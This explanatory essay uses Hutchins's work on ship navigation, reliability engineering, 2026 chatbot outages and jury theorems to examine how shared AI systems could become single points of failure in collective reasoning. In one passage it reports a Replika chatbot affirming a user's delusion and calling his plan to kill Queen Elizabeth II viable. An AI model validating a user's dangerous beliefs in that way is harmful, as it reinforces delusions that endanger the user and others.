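# Distributed cognition between people and AI, and the risk of single points of failure in collective reasoning

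## Distributed cognition, from a ship's bridge to a chatbot

Distributed cognition is the view that a system of people and tools can do the thinking in a task, and that researchers should then study the whole system. The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins developed it in the 1980s and 1990s, largely by watching sailors navigate US Navy ships. Philosophers and AI researchers have since applied it to people who reason with chatbots, where a conclusion may come partly from the person, partly from the software and partly from how the two work together. The ship is easier to learn from because so much of the reasoning there happens out loud or on paper.

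### Fixing a ship's position

Hutchins recounts in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) that he was aboard a Navy ship in November 1980 to learn how the crew ran its steam engines. He spent his last hours at sea on the bridge, partly to get some air. He became interested in the navigation team there, and from 1984 he studied such teams in earnest.

On the open sea, one sailor can usually navigate alone. Near land, the Navy wanted a fresh position every few minutes, which took about five people. Olle Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, and Cosma Shalizi, in *Naval Collective Intelligence*, a 1998 review of Hutchins's book, both describe the routine, which dates from before satellite positioning. The quartermaster of the watch, who is in charge, chooses three landmarks on shore that appear on the chart. Sailors called bearing takers point a telescopic sight at each landmark and read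 its bearing, or compass direction in degrees. They report the number over a telephone circuit, and a recorder writes it in a log. The plotter, who stands beside the recorder, draws a line on the chart through each landmark along the reported bearing. The ship must be on each line, so its position is where the lines cross. The team then uses the ship's heading and planned speed to estimate its next position, and repeats the cycle a few minutes later.

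Two lines are enough to give a position, and Blomberg's simplified account stops at two. But any two lines cross somewhere unless they are parallel, so a misread bearing yields a crossing that looks as good as a correct one. A proper fix therefore uses three lines. As Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error*, the three lines form a small triangle, which grows if any bearing is wrong. If a landmark lies at distance *d* and its bearing is off by an angle *e*, the line misses the ship by *d* × sin *e*. For a landmark three nautical miles away, an error of one degree shifts the line by about 100 meters, which is easy to overlook. If somebody hears 086 as 068, an error of 18 degrees, the line misses the ship by more than nine-tenths of a mile, and the plotter can see at a glance that something is wrong. However, the triangle alone does not show which bearing is wrong, and two wrong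 bearings can happen to bring the lines together neatly in the wrong place.

Nobody on the team does the whole computation. A bearing taker may think of the bearing only as three digits on a scale, and the recorder has a column of such digits. The plotter turns them back into directions, but relies on other people's readings. Hutchins, in a passage that Blomberg quotes, calls each step trivial for the person who takes it; done in the right order, the steps compute the ship's position. Seifert and Hutchins saw a surprising number of mistakes, but the team itself corrected nearly all of them.

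### The system as the thing to study

The practical case for Hutchins's view is that if the whole chain produces the ship's position, a psychologist who tests the five sailors one at a time will not find out how they get it. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000), in *Distributed Cognition*, therefore define a cognitive process by the elements that work together in it, whether or not they are all inside one person's head. They describe three ways a process can be distributed, and the bridge shows all three. It is distributed across people, as the bearings pass from one sailor to the next. It is also distributed between a mind and the objects around it. The plotter thinks with a chart and a pencil, and Hutchins argues that a person with a tool has radically different cognitive properties from the person alone. Finally, it is distributed over time, because surveyors did part of the computation long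 before the ship sailed, when they worked out where the landmarks belong on the chart.

People often confuse this idea with the extended mind, the claim that a tool a person relies on in the right way can be part of that person's mind. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) makes the case with two imaginary visitors to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. We would normally say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. On their view, if Otto had written down 51st Street by mistake, he would have believed the museum was there, even if nothing inside his head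 were different.

Not every notebook qualifies. Otto's does because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily get at the information, and automatically accepts what he finds there. Each entry is also there because he consciously endorsed it in the past, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a belief requires this.

The extended mind theory starts from one organism and concerns how far its mind extends outward. Distributed cognition assumes no center, as Hutchins (2013) points out in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, and it applies to all thinking, including what goes on among the parts of a single brain. This difference matters when the tool is a chatbot. Otto relies on his notebook without checking it, but a sensible person checks a chatbot's answers, and Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, conclude that a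 well-used language model strictly fails Clark and Chalmers's conditions. This has the awkward result that a careless user comes closer to having an extended mind than a careful one. *Coordinated Use of Large Language Models in Academic Research* (2026) likewise holds that using an outside resource is not enough to make it part of an extended cognitive system. Distributed cognition sets no such condition, so the careful user and the careless one each form a system with the chatbot. The two systems differ in what checks a wrong answer must pass before the user believes it. Lucy Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, treats the question as one of degree. A metro map that a tourist uses for a few days is loosely tied into the tourist's thinking, while Otto's notebook is very tightly tied into his.

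Cognitive offloading is a narrower idea than distributed cognition. It means handing a mental task to a tool, such as using a calculator to do a sum. Hollan and colleagues count it among the things a distributed system does, since people offload effort onto their surroundings whenever that is practical. But offloading describes a transfer between a person and a device, and the usual question is how it helps or harms that person. The telescopic sight saves the bearing taker work, but explaining why a bad bearing shows up on a chart two people later requires knowing the order of the steps and who sees what at each one.

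The navigation team also differs from a group that votes. In a vote, each member answers the whole question and a rule combines the answers, so anyone who knows the answers and the rule can work out the result. No bearing taker has an opinion about the ship's position to vote on. Hutchins argues that the way a group is organized gives it cognitive properties that nobody could predict from the properties of its members. The same five sailors would navigate less well if they took two bearings instead of three. Voting and distributed cognition are both forms of collective reasoning, the process by which a group forms beliefs or decisions from its members' judgments and evidence, and they can easily occur together. When people each consult a chatbot before an election, each person and chatbot form a small distributed system, and the vote adds up the outputs of these systems.

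### What a language model adds

A chatbot runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to each fragment that might come next. Its developer trains it by having a computer adjust the function's billions of internal numbers over an enormous body of text until the predictions are good. To produce an answer, the system picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training steers the output toward answers that people find useful or that pass some test of correctness. Osler stresses that predicting text does not in itself involve checking whether a sentence is true. Many current systems can do some checking by searching the web or running a calculation before they reply.

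People draw their own conclusions from what is recorded in a chart or notebook, whereas a language model produces conclusions for them. According to Margondai and colleagues, earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left the composing of thought to people, and generative AI takes over the composing as well. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, list this work as explaining, weighing evidence, comparing options and recommending what to do. They add that fluent prose can make a system seem more authoritative without making it any easier to inspect. Osler notes that people also talk to a chatbot as if to another person while using it as a tool, so it can seem to confirm what they think in a way that a notebook cannot.

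A company can also change a language model, by retraining it or altering the standing instructions it receives before every conversation, while the name on the screen stays the same. And one model serves millions of people. Charts are somewhat similar in both respects. Publishers issue corrections to them, and many ships sail by the same edition, so a misplaced lighthouse could mislead every one of them. But a navigator receives a chart correction as a notice he can read, and a chart covers one stretch of water. The same language model may answer questions about medicine, law and the news on the same afternoon, and its users may have no notice of what changed since the day before.

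In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Andy Clark, who invented Otto with Chalmers, describes building hybrid thinking systems that fluidly take in non-biological resources as "our basic nature". He thinks recognizing this should change how people see both the threats and the promises of AI. Gutoreva and colleagues are much more worried, but they agree that people have long relied on artifacts for memory and calculation, and that this often reorganized mental work rather than diminishing it. Thinking with a machine is therefore no cause for alarm in itself. But the history isn't much comfort either, because it covers tools that store and calculate, such as charts, and leaves open how people will fare with one that can argue persuasively for its own accuracy.

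### Whose chart is it?

Shalizi accepted that sailors can spread a computation over several people and thought this close to common sense. But he disagreed with Hutchins that the system itself has representations, things that stand for other things as a pencil line stands for a direction. The chart, Shalizi wrote, "is not an internal representation for the ship, but an external one" for the quartermaster. It seemed to him that every representation in the book could be traced to a particular person. He thought brains were different because nobody can pin an idea to a particular neuron, so we have to speak of the whole brain. He also thought an orthodox psychologist could accept the facts and describe the bridge as a special environment in which ordinary individual problem-solvers work.

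Blomberg separates the claim that a team with its instruments computes from the claim that it has a form of agency, with its own perception and memory. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa can accept the first, since they regard Hutchins's subject as naturally occurring computation, but they reserve the word "cognition" for what happens in brains. Hutchins made both claims in 1995, and Blomberg notes that Hutchins defended words such as "remembering" as more than metaphors for what a team does, if not always consistently. Shalizi's objection has real force against the 1995 position. By 2013 Hutchins was describing distributed cognition as a way of looking at the world rather than a claim about its nature. This version escapes the objection, but Hutchins himself says that no experiment could prove or disprove a perspective. The perspective therefore can't count as evidence for anything,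 and whatever people learn has to come from the particular questions it helps them ask.

One can study errors without settling this argument. A bad bearing enlarges the triangle on the chart whether or not the ship thinks, and one can still ask where the wrong number came from and how far it traveled. Shalizi's insistence on real individuals is useful here because it prompts one to ask who in particular could have noticed the error. Writers on AI have set aside similar questions about what counts as a mind. *From Consumption to Reflection* (2026) counts language models as parts of a reasoning system because they shape the reasoning, even if they have no intentions of their own. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that anyone who systematically disrupts the AI system a person reasons with owes a justification, even if that system is only scaffolding for the mind rather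 than part of it.

Osler's main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who believed that he was a trained assassin. In December 2021 he spent weeks telling a chatbot on the companion app Replika about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot affirmed his belief and called the plan viable, and he went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Osler holds that the delusion spanned Chail and the software. Readers who reject that claim can still accept that the false belief began with Chail, and that the software agreed with him when a friend might have objected.

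When people reason together with AI systems, where do errors start, who can catch them, and whose word do people accept as final? If a great many people rely on the same few systems, can one fault mislead them all at once, with no independent check to reveal it, like the third bearing line on a ship's chart?

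## What counts as a single point of failure in reasoning

Reliability engineers call a part a single point of failure if its failure alone makes the system fail, because nothing else does its job. A car has one fuel pump, and when the pump breaks, the car stops. A flat tire also stops the car, but a driver with a spare can change the tire and carry on. The definition does not depend on how often the part breaks, so a pump that runs for thirty years is still a single point of failure.

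Whether a part is a single point of failure depends on the job and on what else can do it. If a rock is missing from the chart on Hutchins's ship, three perfect bearings will not reveal it, so the chart is a single point of failure for avoiding that rock. If someone aboard is also measuring the depth of the water, it no longer is.

### How much backups help

Engineers deal with single points of failure by adding backups. Suppose *n* parts can each do the whole job, and each fails with probability *p*. If their failures are independent, so that one part's failure makes another's no more likely, they all fail together with probability *p*^*n*. Three such parts that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in a thousand.

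Backups often share a weakness, though. In 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and disabled all but one of its emergency diesel generators. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: several seemingly separate parts fail at once, for one shared reason. A simple way to allow for it is to split each part's failures in two. A share β (the Greek letter beta) strikes every part at once, and the rest strike the parts separately. The chance that everything fails is then about

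β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)^*n*

The first term is the chance of the shared event, and the second is the chance that all the parts fail separately. With *p* = 0.1, *n* = 3 and β = 0.2, the first term is 0.02 and the second is about 0.0005. The total is about twenty times the 0.001 expected if the parts failed independently. The first term does not contain *n*, so extra backups cannot reduce it.

| Share of failures that strike every part (β) | Chance that all 3 parts fail | Chance that all 10 parts fail |
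|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.0000000001 |
| 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the bottom row the backups are worthless, and whatever the parts share is a single point of failure.

How to keep people's mistakes independent is less obvious than how to move a generator to higher ground. Some software engineers hoped to do it by having several programmers write the same program separately and having the versions vote on each answer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Working from one specification, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then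 ran the versions on a million random inputs.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than one input in a hundred. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent errors at the same failure rates would have produced about 130 such inputs. On each of two inputs, eight programs failed together. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake, and others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same awkward geometry. These shared failures could occur without copying because everyone found the same parts of the problem hard.

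The extra versions were still worth having. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a majority vote among three versions picked at random would have failed on about 37 of the million inputs, while a typical single version failed on about 700. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have failed about once. Three versions were therefore roughly 19 times as reliable as one, but independence would have made them more than 600 times as reliable.

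### Cascades, bottlenecks and monocultures

An outage at OpenAI on July 19, 2026, was a cascading failure, in which one part's failure causes the next, rather than a common-cause failure. According to OpenAI (2026), one copy of a database became unavailable during maintenance, and the remaining copies in the region could not handle the full load. Requests slowed or failed, which put more load on the services around the database. Automatic rerouting moved too little traffic elsewhere, so protective controls began to reject requests until engineers redirected the traffic by hand.

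Four days later, network maintenance went wrong at one of the company's suppliers. OpenAI (2026) reports errors in ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the interface that other businesses use to access its models. This was a common-cause failure, because the products all relied on the same network and did not bring one another down. The supplier's automatic defenses against attacks then set off a second wave of disruption, which shows that safeguards can fail too.

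In another incident, OpenAI traced problems in the same three products to an internal service that supports logins, among other things, and that had been broken by an incompatible configuration update. The service was a single point of failure for the products, and its breakdown was a common cause of their problems. A common-cause failure is an event, whereas a single point of failure is a gap in a design that can exist for years before anything fails.

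A bottleneck is a part through which everything has to pass, and it can do harm even when it works perfectly. Hallgren (2026), in *Open Problems in AI-Mediated Epistemic Resilience*, imagines two communities that get nearly all their information about each other through one intermediary. Whoever runs the intermediary can shape what both communities believe without censoring any messages. If the intermediary broke and there were no way around it, it would also be a single point of failure.

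A monoculture exists when people make all or most decisions of one kind with the same system, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) discusses how teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, can fail. In a cascade, one agent's mistake spreads to the others. In what Reid and colleagues call monoculture collapse, agents built on similar models fail on the same input because they share a weakness. Checking what the agents send each other could stop a cascade, but it would not prevent several agents from making the same mistake separately. Reid and colleagues consider only agents that one organization controls. People who use chatbots are a much looser group, but the distinction also applies to them, since a false belief can spread from one person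 to the next or many people can each get it from their own chatbot.

### Outages, wrong answers and altered answers

A group's reasoning has a single point of failure if one source's failure is enough to leave the group with a wrong conclusion or none, because nothing else would supply the right conclusion or expose the mistake. An AI system that many people share can fail by being unavailable or by giving wrong answers. Someone can also alter its answers on purpose, as when an xAI employee changed the instructions of the company's chatbot, Grok, without permission in May 2025.

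People notice an outage at once because it interrupts them. When ChatGPT failed on September 3, 2026, users sent more than 340,000 reports to the outage tracker Downdetector, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Duke University's OIT posted updates for staff and students the same day on its status page, *AI* (2026).

A wrong answer, by contrast, looks just like a right one. For example, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a database of AI incidents. Its entry *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide* (2026) includes an AI-generated summary of what seem to be these outages. The summary gives the date as June 3, 2024, more than two years too early. It is labeled as AI-written, but a reader who did not already know the correct date would have no particular reason to doubt the one given.

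Protecting against wrong answers takes more backups than protecting against outages. When a system stops working, its users know to switch, so two systems are enough to survive the loss of one. But when a system is wrong, its users have to consult a second one even though the first seems fine, and if the two disagree, they need a third to break the tie. In general, surviving *f* stopped systems takes *f* + 1 systems, while outvoting *f* wrong ones takes 2*f* + 1. Outvoting fails if too many of the systems are wrong in the same way.

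Sources that seem to back one another up may all rely on a single source. Hallgren's main example is the October 2002 estimate in which US intelligence agencies concluded with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Several agencies seemed to confirm one another, but most of the reporting on mobile weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball. Hallgren's paper is an unfinished draft with many citations missing, but a US presidential commission had reached the same conclusion about this reporting in 2005 and found that Curveball had made his story up.

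Deliberate changes are even harder to catch. An accidental fault can affect any answer, including answers to questions that some users know a lot about, but a person who tampers with a system can change only the few answers that users are unlikely to check. The formula with β is a poor guide to the risk of tampering because it deals with accidental faults.

Hallgren separates obvious failures, which a society recognizes and can correct, from failures that it loses the ability to see. He counts the 2008 financial crisis as obvious, yet he also uses it to show how banks that seemed independent had built their risk models on the same assumptions, which is a hidden error. Both descriptions fit because the error went unnoticed for years and became obvious to everyone when the losses came. Wrong answers from AI systems probably also vary in how soon people notice them. A user finds out within minutes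 that computer code does not run, but a false belief about medieval history may never cause that user any trouble.

### The morning of September 3, 2026

Three leading chatbots failed within an hour and a half of each other that morning, which makes the outages a good test of the definition. According to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, errors in Anthropic's Claude began at about 6:23 a.m. Pacific time and Grok's outage at 6:30. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's trouble started at around 7:43. All three companies had announced fixes by shortly after 10 a.m.

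Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, blamed an outage at its Memphis data center and apologized to its "impacted compute partners." Anthropic rents computing capacity from the same group, for $1.25 billion a month according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Simon Willison (2026). The Memphis outage may therefore have hit Claude as well as Grok, which would make it a common-cause failure. But Anthropic mentioned only an "infrastructure issue," and Xinhua found no public confirmation that the outages had a common cause.

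OpenAI gave a different explanation for ChatGPT's outage, a routing error. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* noted that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and the network company Cloudflare reported no trouble of their own. Some people suggested a cascade, in which users who had lost access to Claude and Grok switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, but there is little other evidence for this, and a routing error can happen without a surge in users.

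Other services kept going. Gizmodo's *All the Major AI Chatbots Are Experiencing Outages Right Now*, written during the outages, found no reports of trouble from users of the AI search service Perplexity. Some people reported problems with Google's Gemini, but CircleID found no matching incident in Google's records. Anyone who only wanted a chatbot could probably have found one, so even if one data center took down both Grok and Claude, it was not a single point of failure for access to AI in general.

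The situation was different for people who depended on particular products. The coding tool Cursor uses models from several developers but still had problems because Grok and Claude failed at the same time. A company that planned to switch from Claude to ChatGPT in an emergency would have found both down for part of the morning. CircleID pointed out that this would be just as inconvenient if the failures were unrelated.

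These services fail often, which makes coincidence more plausible. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports an analysis of Downdetector data by Ookla, a company that measures internet performance. Ookla counted a major disruption whenever a service drew more than ten times its normal daily number of user reports. Leading AI services had 6 disruption days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini 7, Microsoft's Copilot 3 and ChatGPT 2. These figures add up to 51, so a day on which two services failed counts twice.

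Claude had 39 bad days out of 90, so by chance alone it would have had one on about 43 percent of ChatGPT's bad days. An overlap within the same hour and a half, with Grok down too, is much less likely. The figures are also counts of complaints from early in the year, so they are weak evidence of the odds in September. They make coincidence plausible but don't show that it happened.

Ookla's lead analyst, Luke Kehoe, said such patterns were making AI "a deeper single point of failure than cloud alone," since businesses take on the AI provider's risks on top of those of the cloud company beneath it. He is right that each extra layer is another thing that can break. But Ookla's counts measure how often services fail, which is closer to *p* in the formula than to β, and a part that fails every week is not a single point of failure if something else can do its job. The counts are mildly reassuring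 on that point, because ChatGPT had only 2 disruption days in the quarter, so at least 37 of Claude's 39 did not overlap with them. This covers only whether the services were running, though, and two services that go down on different days can still give the same wrong answer.

### A textbook error and a private one

Shared sources of error are much older than AI. In 1923 the zoologist Theophilus Painter reported that human cells have 48 chromosomes. Textbooks repeated the number for three decades, and several researchers who counted for themselves also got 48. In 1956 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan used a better way of spreading the chromosomes out under a microscope and reported the correct number, 46.

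The textbooks were a common cause of error for millions of students. For a student with no microscope, they were close to a single point of failure. Biology as a whole was less vulnerable, since anyone with the right equipment could check the count. Even so, the recounts were weaker backups than they seemed, because the researchers used similar methods and probably expected to see 48. Having the same claim in print for everybody eventually helped. Tjio and Levan knew exactly what they were contradicting, and once they had shown it to be wrong, everyone could correct the same number.

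Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a wrong answer can reach only one person. A model may tell one user that a museum closes at five and give a thousand others the right time. If that user checks nothing else, the chatbot is a single point of failure for the user's plans, but not for the city, since the other thousand visitors know when the museum closes. Even if chatbots made many such errors, the errors would differ between users, and a group that compared notes could correct most of them. However, nobody else can object to an answer that only one user has seen.

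A fault in a widely used model is worrying for collective reasoning because it can reach as many people as an error in a textbook and is harder to notice. It appears in private conversations, often in different words each time, and a specialist who would spot it in print may never ask the question that brings it out.

### The concentration argument

The concentration argument holds that this could happen on a large scale. It has four premises:

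1. Many people reason through a few AI systems.
2. These systems err alike, so that their wrong answers tend to fall on the same questions and in the same direction.
3. People take over the systems' errors.
4. Other means of catching those errors, such as people's own skills and independent sources, grow weaker.

The conclusion is that one fault can mislead much of a society's reasoning, and that nobody corrects it.

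Premise 1 describes something close to a monoculture, with a few companies as possible bottlenecks. That alone goes a long way toward making an outage serious, because the harm from an outage doesn't depend on people adopting a system's errors. Premise 2 supports common-cause failure. It matters only because people use more than one system. If rival systems make the same mistakes, switching between them is a weaker safeguard than it appears. Premise 2 matters less for tampering, because someone who alters one company's system can mislead that company's users however well the others work. Premise 3 supports a cascade, in which people believe a system's error and perhaps pass it on to others. Only premise 4 supports a single point of failure in the engineer's sense, because only it concerns whether anything else does the same job.

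Each premise can be partly true. As an invented example, if 60 percent of people put a question to systems that share a fault, half of them believe the wrong answer, and another source later corrects a fifth of those believers, then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 24 percent of the population, stays misled. Because these shares multiply, halving either the share who ask or the share who believe the answer halves the share who stay misled, and better correction reduces it further.

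Calling AI systems a "single point of failure" is the strongest version of a claim that comes in degrees. Taken literally, it means that nothing else would do their job if they failed, so one accurate, widely read newspaper would be enough to make it false. The weaker claim that a single fault could leave a quarter of the population believing something false could still be true even if such a newspaper existed.

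## Why a group needs errors that differ

If 40 out of 101 people get a yes-or-no question wrong, the majority still gets it right, and nobody has to find out who was wrong or why. But voting fails if most people make the same mistake. Mathematics partly determines how much errors can overlap before voting stops helping. This limit bears on two premises of the concentration argument, that AI systems make similar errors and that people adopt those errors.

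### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the basic result, known as Condorcet's jury theorem, in 1785. It concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters err independently, then the majority is more likely to be right the larger the group is (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties). Its chance of being right approaches 100 percent as the group grows.

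Suppose a town's residents vote on a series of such questions, for example whether an old bridge can carry a loaded bus, and each resident is right 60 percent of the time. If only three of them vote, the majority is right when all three are right, which has probability 0.6³ = 0.216, or when exactly two are, which can happen in three ways and has probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. Together that makes about 65 percent, slightly better than one person alone. For *n* voters, the chance of a correct majority is

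the sum of C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), for every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 up to *n*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. With 101 voters this comes to about 98 percent. On average about 61 of them are right, and the number seldom falls as low as 50.

In a large group, each member needs only a very small advantage over chance for the majority to be almost certainly right. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that 100,000 voters who are each right 51 percent of the time would produce a correct majority with probability 0.99999999987. They take this as a sign that something is wrong with the premises behind the calculation, since real electorates are far from infallible. The same premises imply that a group whose members are usually wrong will do worse than its members. If each of 101 voters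 were right only 40 percent of the time, the majority would be wrong about 98 percent of the time.

### An adviser everyone can ask

If all 101 residents adopt the answers of the same adviser, perhaps a chatbot, that is right 90 percent of the time, each resident's accuracy rises from 60 to 90 percent. But they now all vote the same way, so the group is right only when the adviser is, and the group's accuracy falls from 98 to 90 percent. With only three voters, the same adviser raises the majority's accuracy from 65 to 90 percent.

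Most people follow an adviser only some of the time. Suppose each resident follows it with probability *d* and otherwise judges alone. When the adviser is wrong, the only correct votes come from people who judge alone and get it right, so each vote is correct with probability 0.6 × (1 − *d*). A majority tends to be right in these cases only if

0.6 × (1 − *d*) > 0.5, which means *d* < 1/6

Once *d* exceeds one sixth, the majority tends to go wrong whenever the adviser does.

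| Chance that each person follows the adviser (*d*) | Each person is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 101 is right when the adviser is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 65% | 98% | 98% |
| 5% | 61.5% | 67% | 99% | 92% |
| 10% | 63% | 69% | 98% | 79% |
| 1/6 | 65% | 72% | 95% | 50% |
| 30% | 69% | 77% | 91% | 5% |
| 50% | 75% | 83% | 90% | under 1% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0% |

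A little deference helps even the large group. With more deference, individuals and small groups keep improving while the large group gets worse, so a researcher who tested the adviser on one person at a time would see only gains. The large group's overall loss is only eight percentage points, but the last column changes far more. The group goes from overruling nearly all the adviser's errors to overruling none, which makes the adviser a single point of failure for the vote.

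Theorists call such an adviser an opinion leader and have studied models like this one since the 1980s. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) covers a general version with any number of possible answers. If voters who judge alone favor the correct answer over every rival by an average margin of Δ*p*, a very large group will find it, however bad the leader is, as long as the chance of following the leader stays below Δ*p*/(Δ*p* + 1). In the town, the margin is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the threshold is 0.2/1.2, again one sixth. The guarantee is cautious for groups of ordinary size. For the 101 residents with *d* at 10 percent, the guaranteed accuracy is only about 75 percent, while the true figure is 98 percent.

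### Averages, and how many people a group is worth

Many questions have a number for an answer, and groups often average their estimates instead of voting. The social scientist Scott Page popularized a simple rule for this case as the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates

The variance is the average squared distance between the estimates and their average, so it measures how much people differ. Suppose the bridge can really carry 20 tons, and two people estimate 16 and 22. Their squared errors are 16 and 4, which average 10. Their mean estimate is 19, each of them is 3 away from it, and the variance is 9. The theorem gives a squared error of 10 − 9 = 1 for the mean, which is correct, since 19 is off by 1. If they had estimated 24 and 22, each would have been just as far off, but the variance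 would be 1 and the squared error of their mean would be 9. The mean is worse in this case because errors cancel only when they are on opposite sides of the truth.

The theorem follows from the fact that each person's error equals their distance from the group's average plus the average's own error. When we square these sums and average them over the group, the cross terms vanish because distances from an average add up to zero. The theorem therefore holds for any set of estimates, independent or not. It gives no reason to invite wild guesses, because they increase the members' errors as well as the variance.

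Applying the theorem to the town shows that copying the adviser improves the group's average answer, even though it makes the majority vote less accurate. If each correct vote scores 1 and each wrong vote scores 0, the share of correct votes can be treated as the group's estimate of the truth, which is 1. When the residents judge alone, their average squared error is 0.40, the variance is about 0.24, and the group's squared error is about 0.16. When they all copy the adviser, their average squared error falls to 0.10, the variance to zero, and the group's squared error to 0.10. The majority vote gets worse because it turns 60 percent support into a near-certain win, and so benefits far more from independent judgment than an average does. How much a shared adviser harms a group therefore depends partly on how the group combines its members' answers.

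Statisticians have a formula for how many independent estimates a group is really worth. Suppose *n* estimates all have variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho). The correlation is 0 when one person's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 when the two always err together and to the same degree. It is negative when their errors tend to offset each other. The variance of the group's average is then σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. An average of *m* independent estimates has variance σ²/*m*, and the two are equal when

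*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.1, the 101 residents are worth about nine independent people. Adding residents cannot raise this number, *m*, above ten, because it approaches 1/ρ as the group grows.

Karge's main contribution is to express an opinion leader's influence as correlations. If the leader and the voters are equally accurate, ρ is *d*². In general it is *d*² × *a*(1 − *a*)/(*v*(1 − *v*)), where *a* is the leader's accuracy and *v* is the accuracy of the votes people finally cast. In the town, where *d* is one sixth, ρ is only 0.011. The residents are still equivalent to 48 independent people under the effective-number formula, but they are at the point where the adviser's errors begin to carry the majority. The correlation is low because it is averaged over all questions, and the adviser gets nine tenths of them right. A group of people or AI models can therefore have a low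 average correlation and still fail nearly every time its adviser does.

### Common causes

People can also make the same mistakes without following anyone, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks several economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and doesn't let them talk to one another. They all read the same published figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are. Most reasonable economists will then reach the same wrong answer. This can also happen if they all learned the same mistaken theory.

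Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Independent Opinions?*, distinguish four senses of "independent". Under unconditional independence, one person's opinion gives no information about another's. Competent people's opinions fail this test, because a juror who thinks the defendant is guilty is probably right, so the next juror will probably think so too. Standard versions of Condorcet's theorem use state-conditional independence, which requires only that opinions give no information about one another once we know the correct answer. This condition fails if sunny weather puts all the jurors in a forgiving mood. Common-cause-conditional independence instead requires that opinions give no information about one another once we know everything that influences more than one of them, including the weather. Opinions meet this condition as long as people don't influence one another directly, but the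 common causes may not determine the correct answer. Problem-conditional independence therefore holds both the common causes and the correct answer fixed.

Jury theorems assume that people are independent and competent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a fundamental tension between these two assumptions. Holding more of a case's circumstances fixed makes it easier to believe that people are independent but harder to believe that they are competent. For example, jurors may be right more often than not across all trials, but probably not across trials in which an honest-looking witness is lying.

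Their own jury theorem allows for such cases. It assumes that voters are independent once we fix the problem they face, and that they tend toward competence, meaning that their accuracy is above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by the same amount. Under these assumptions, "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups." Suppose people are right 60 percent of the time on ordinary questions, which make up 80 percent of the total, and 40 percent of the time on the rest, where the evidence is misleading. One person is right 56 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 79 percent of the time. No majority, however large, does better than 80 percent, because adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the misleading questions. Better evidence or education could raise that ceiling.

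Even the second half of that slogan can fail in the town with its adviser. If *d* is 30 percent, each resident has a 72 percent chance of being right when the adviser is right and a 42 percent chance when it is wrong. Residents would tend toward competence only if a 58 percent chance of being right occurred at least as often as a 42 percent chance, but it never occurs. Their majority is most accurate, at 91.4 percent, with about 35 residents. Its accuracy falls to 90.5 percent with 101 residents and approaches 90 percent as more people join.

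### Following a leader selectively

In the town, residents decide at random when to follow the adviser, but they could do better by choosing when to follow. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argues that voters can defer to a leader, become more accurate and still be independent in the sense Condorcet's theorem requires. His example has two voters and a leader who is right 80 percent of the time. Deference raises each voter's accuracy from 55 to 60 percent. The two voters are both right 36 percent of the time, which is 0.6 × 0.6, as it should be if they are independent.

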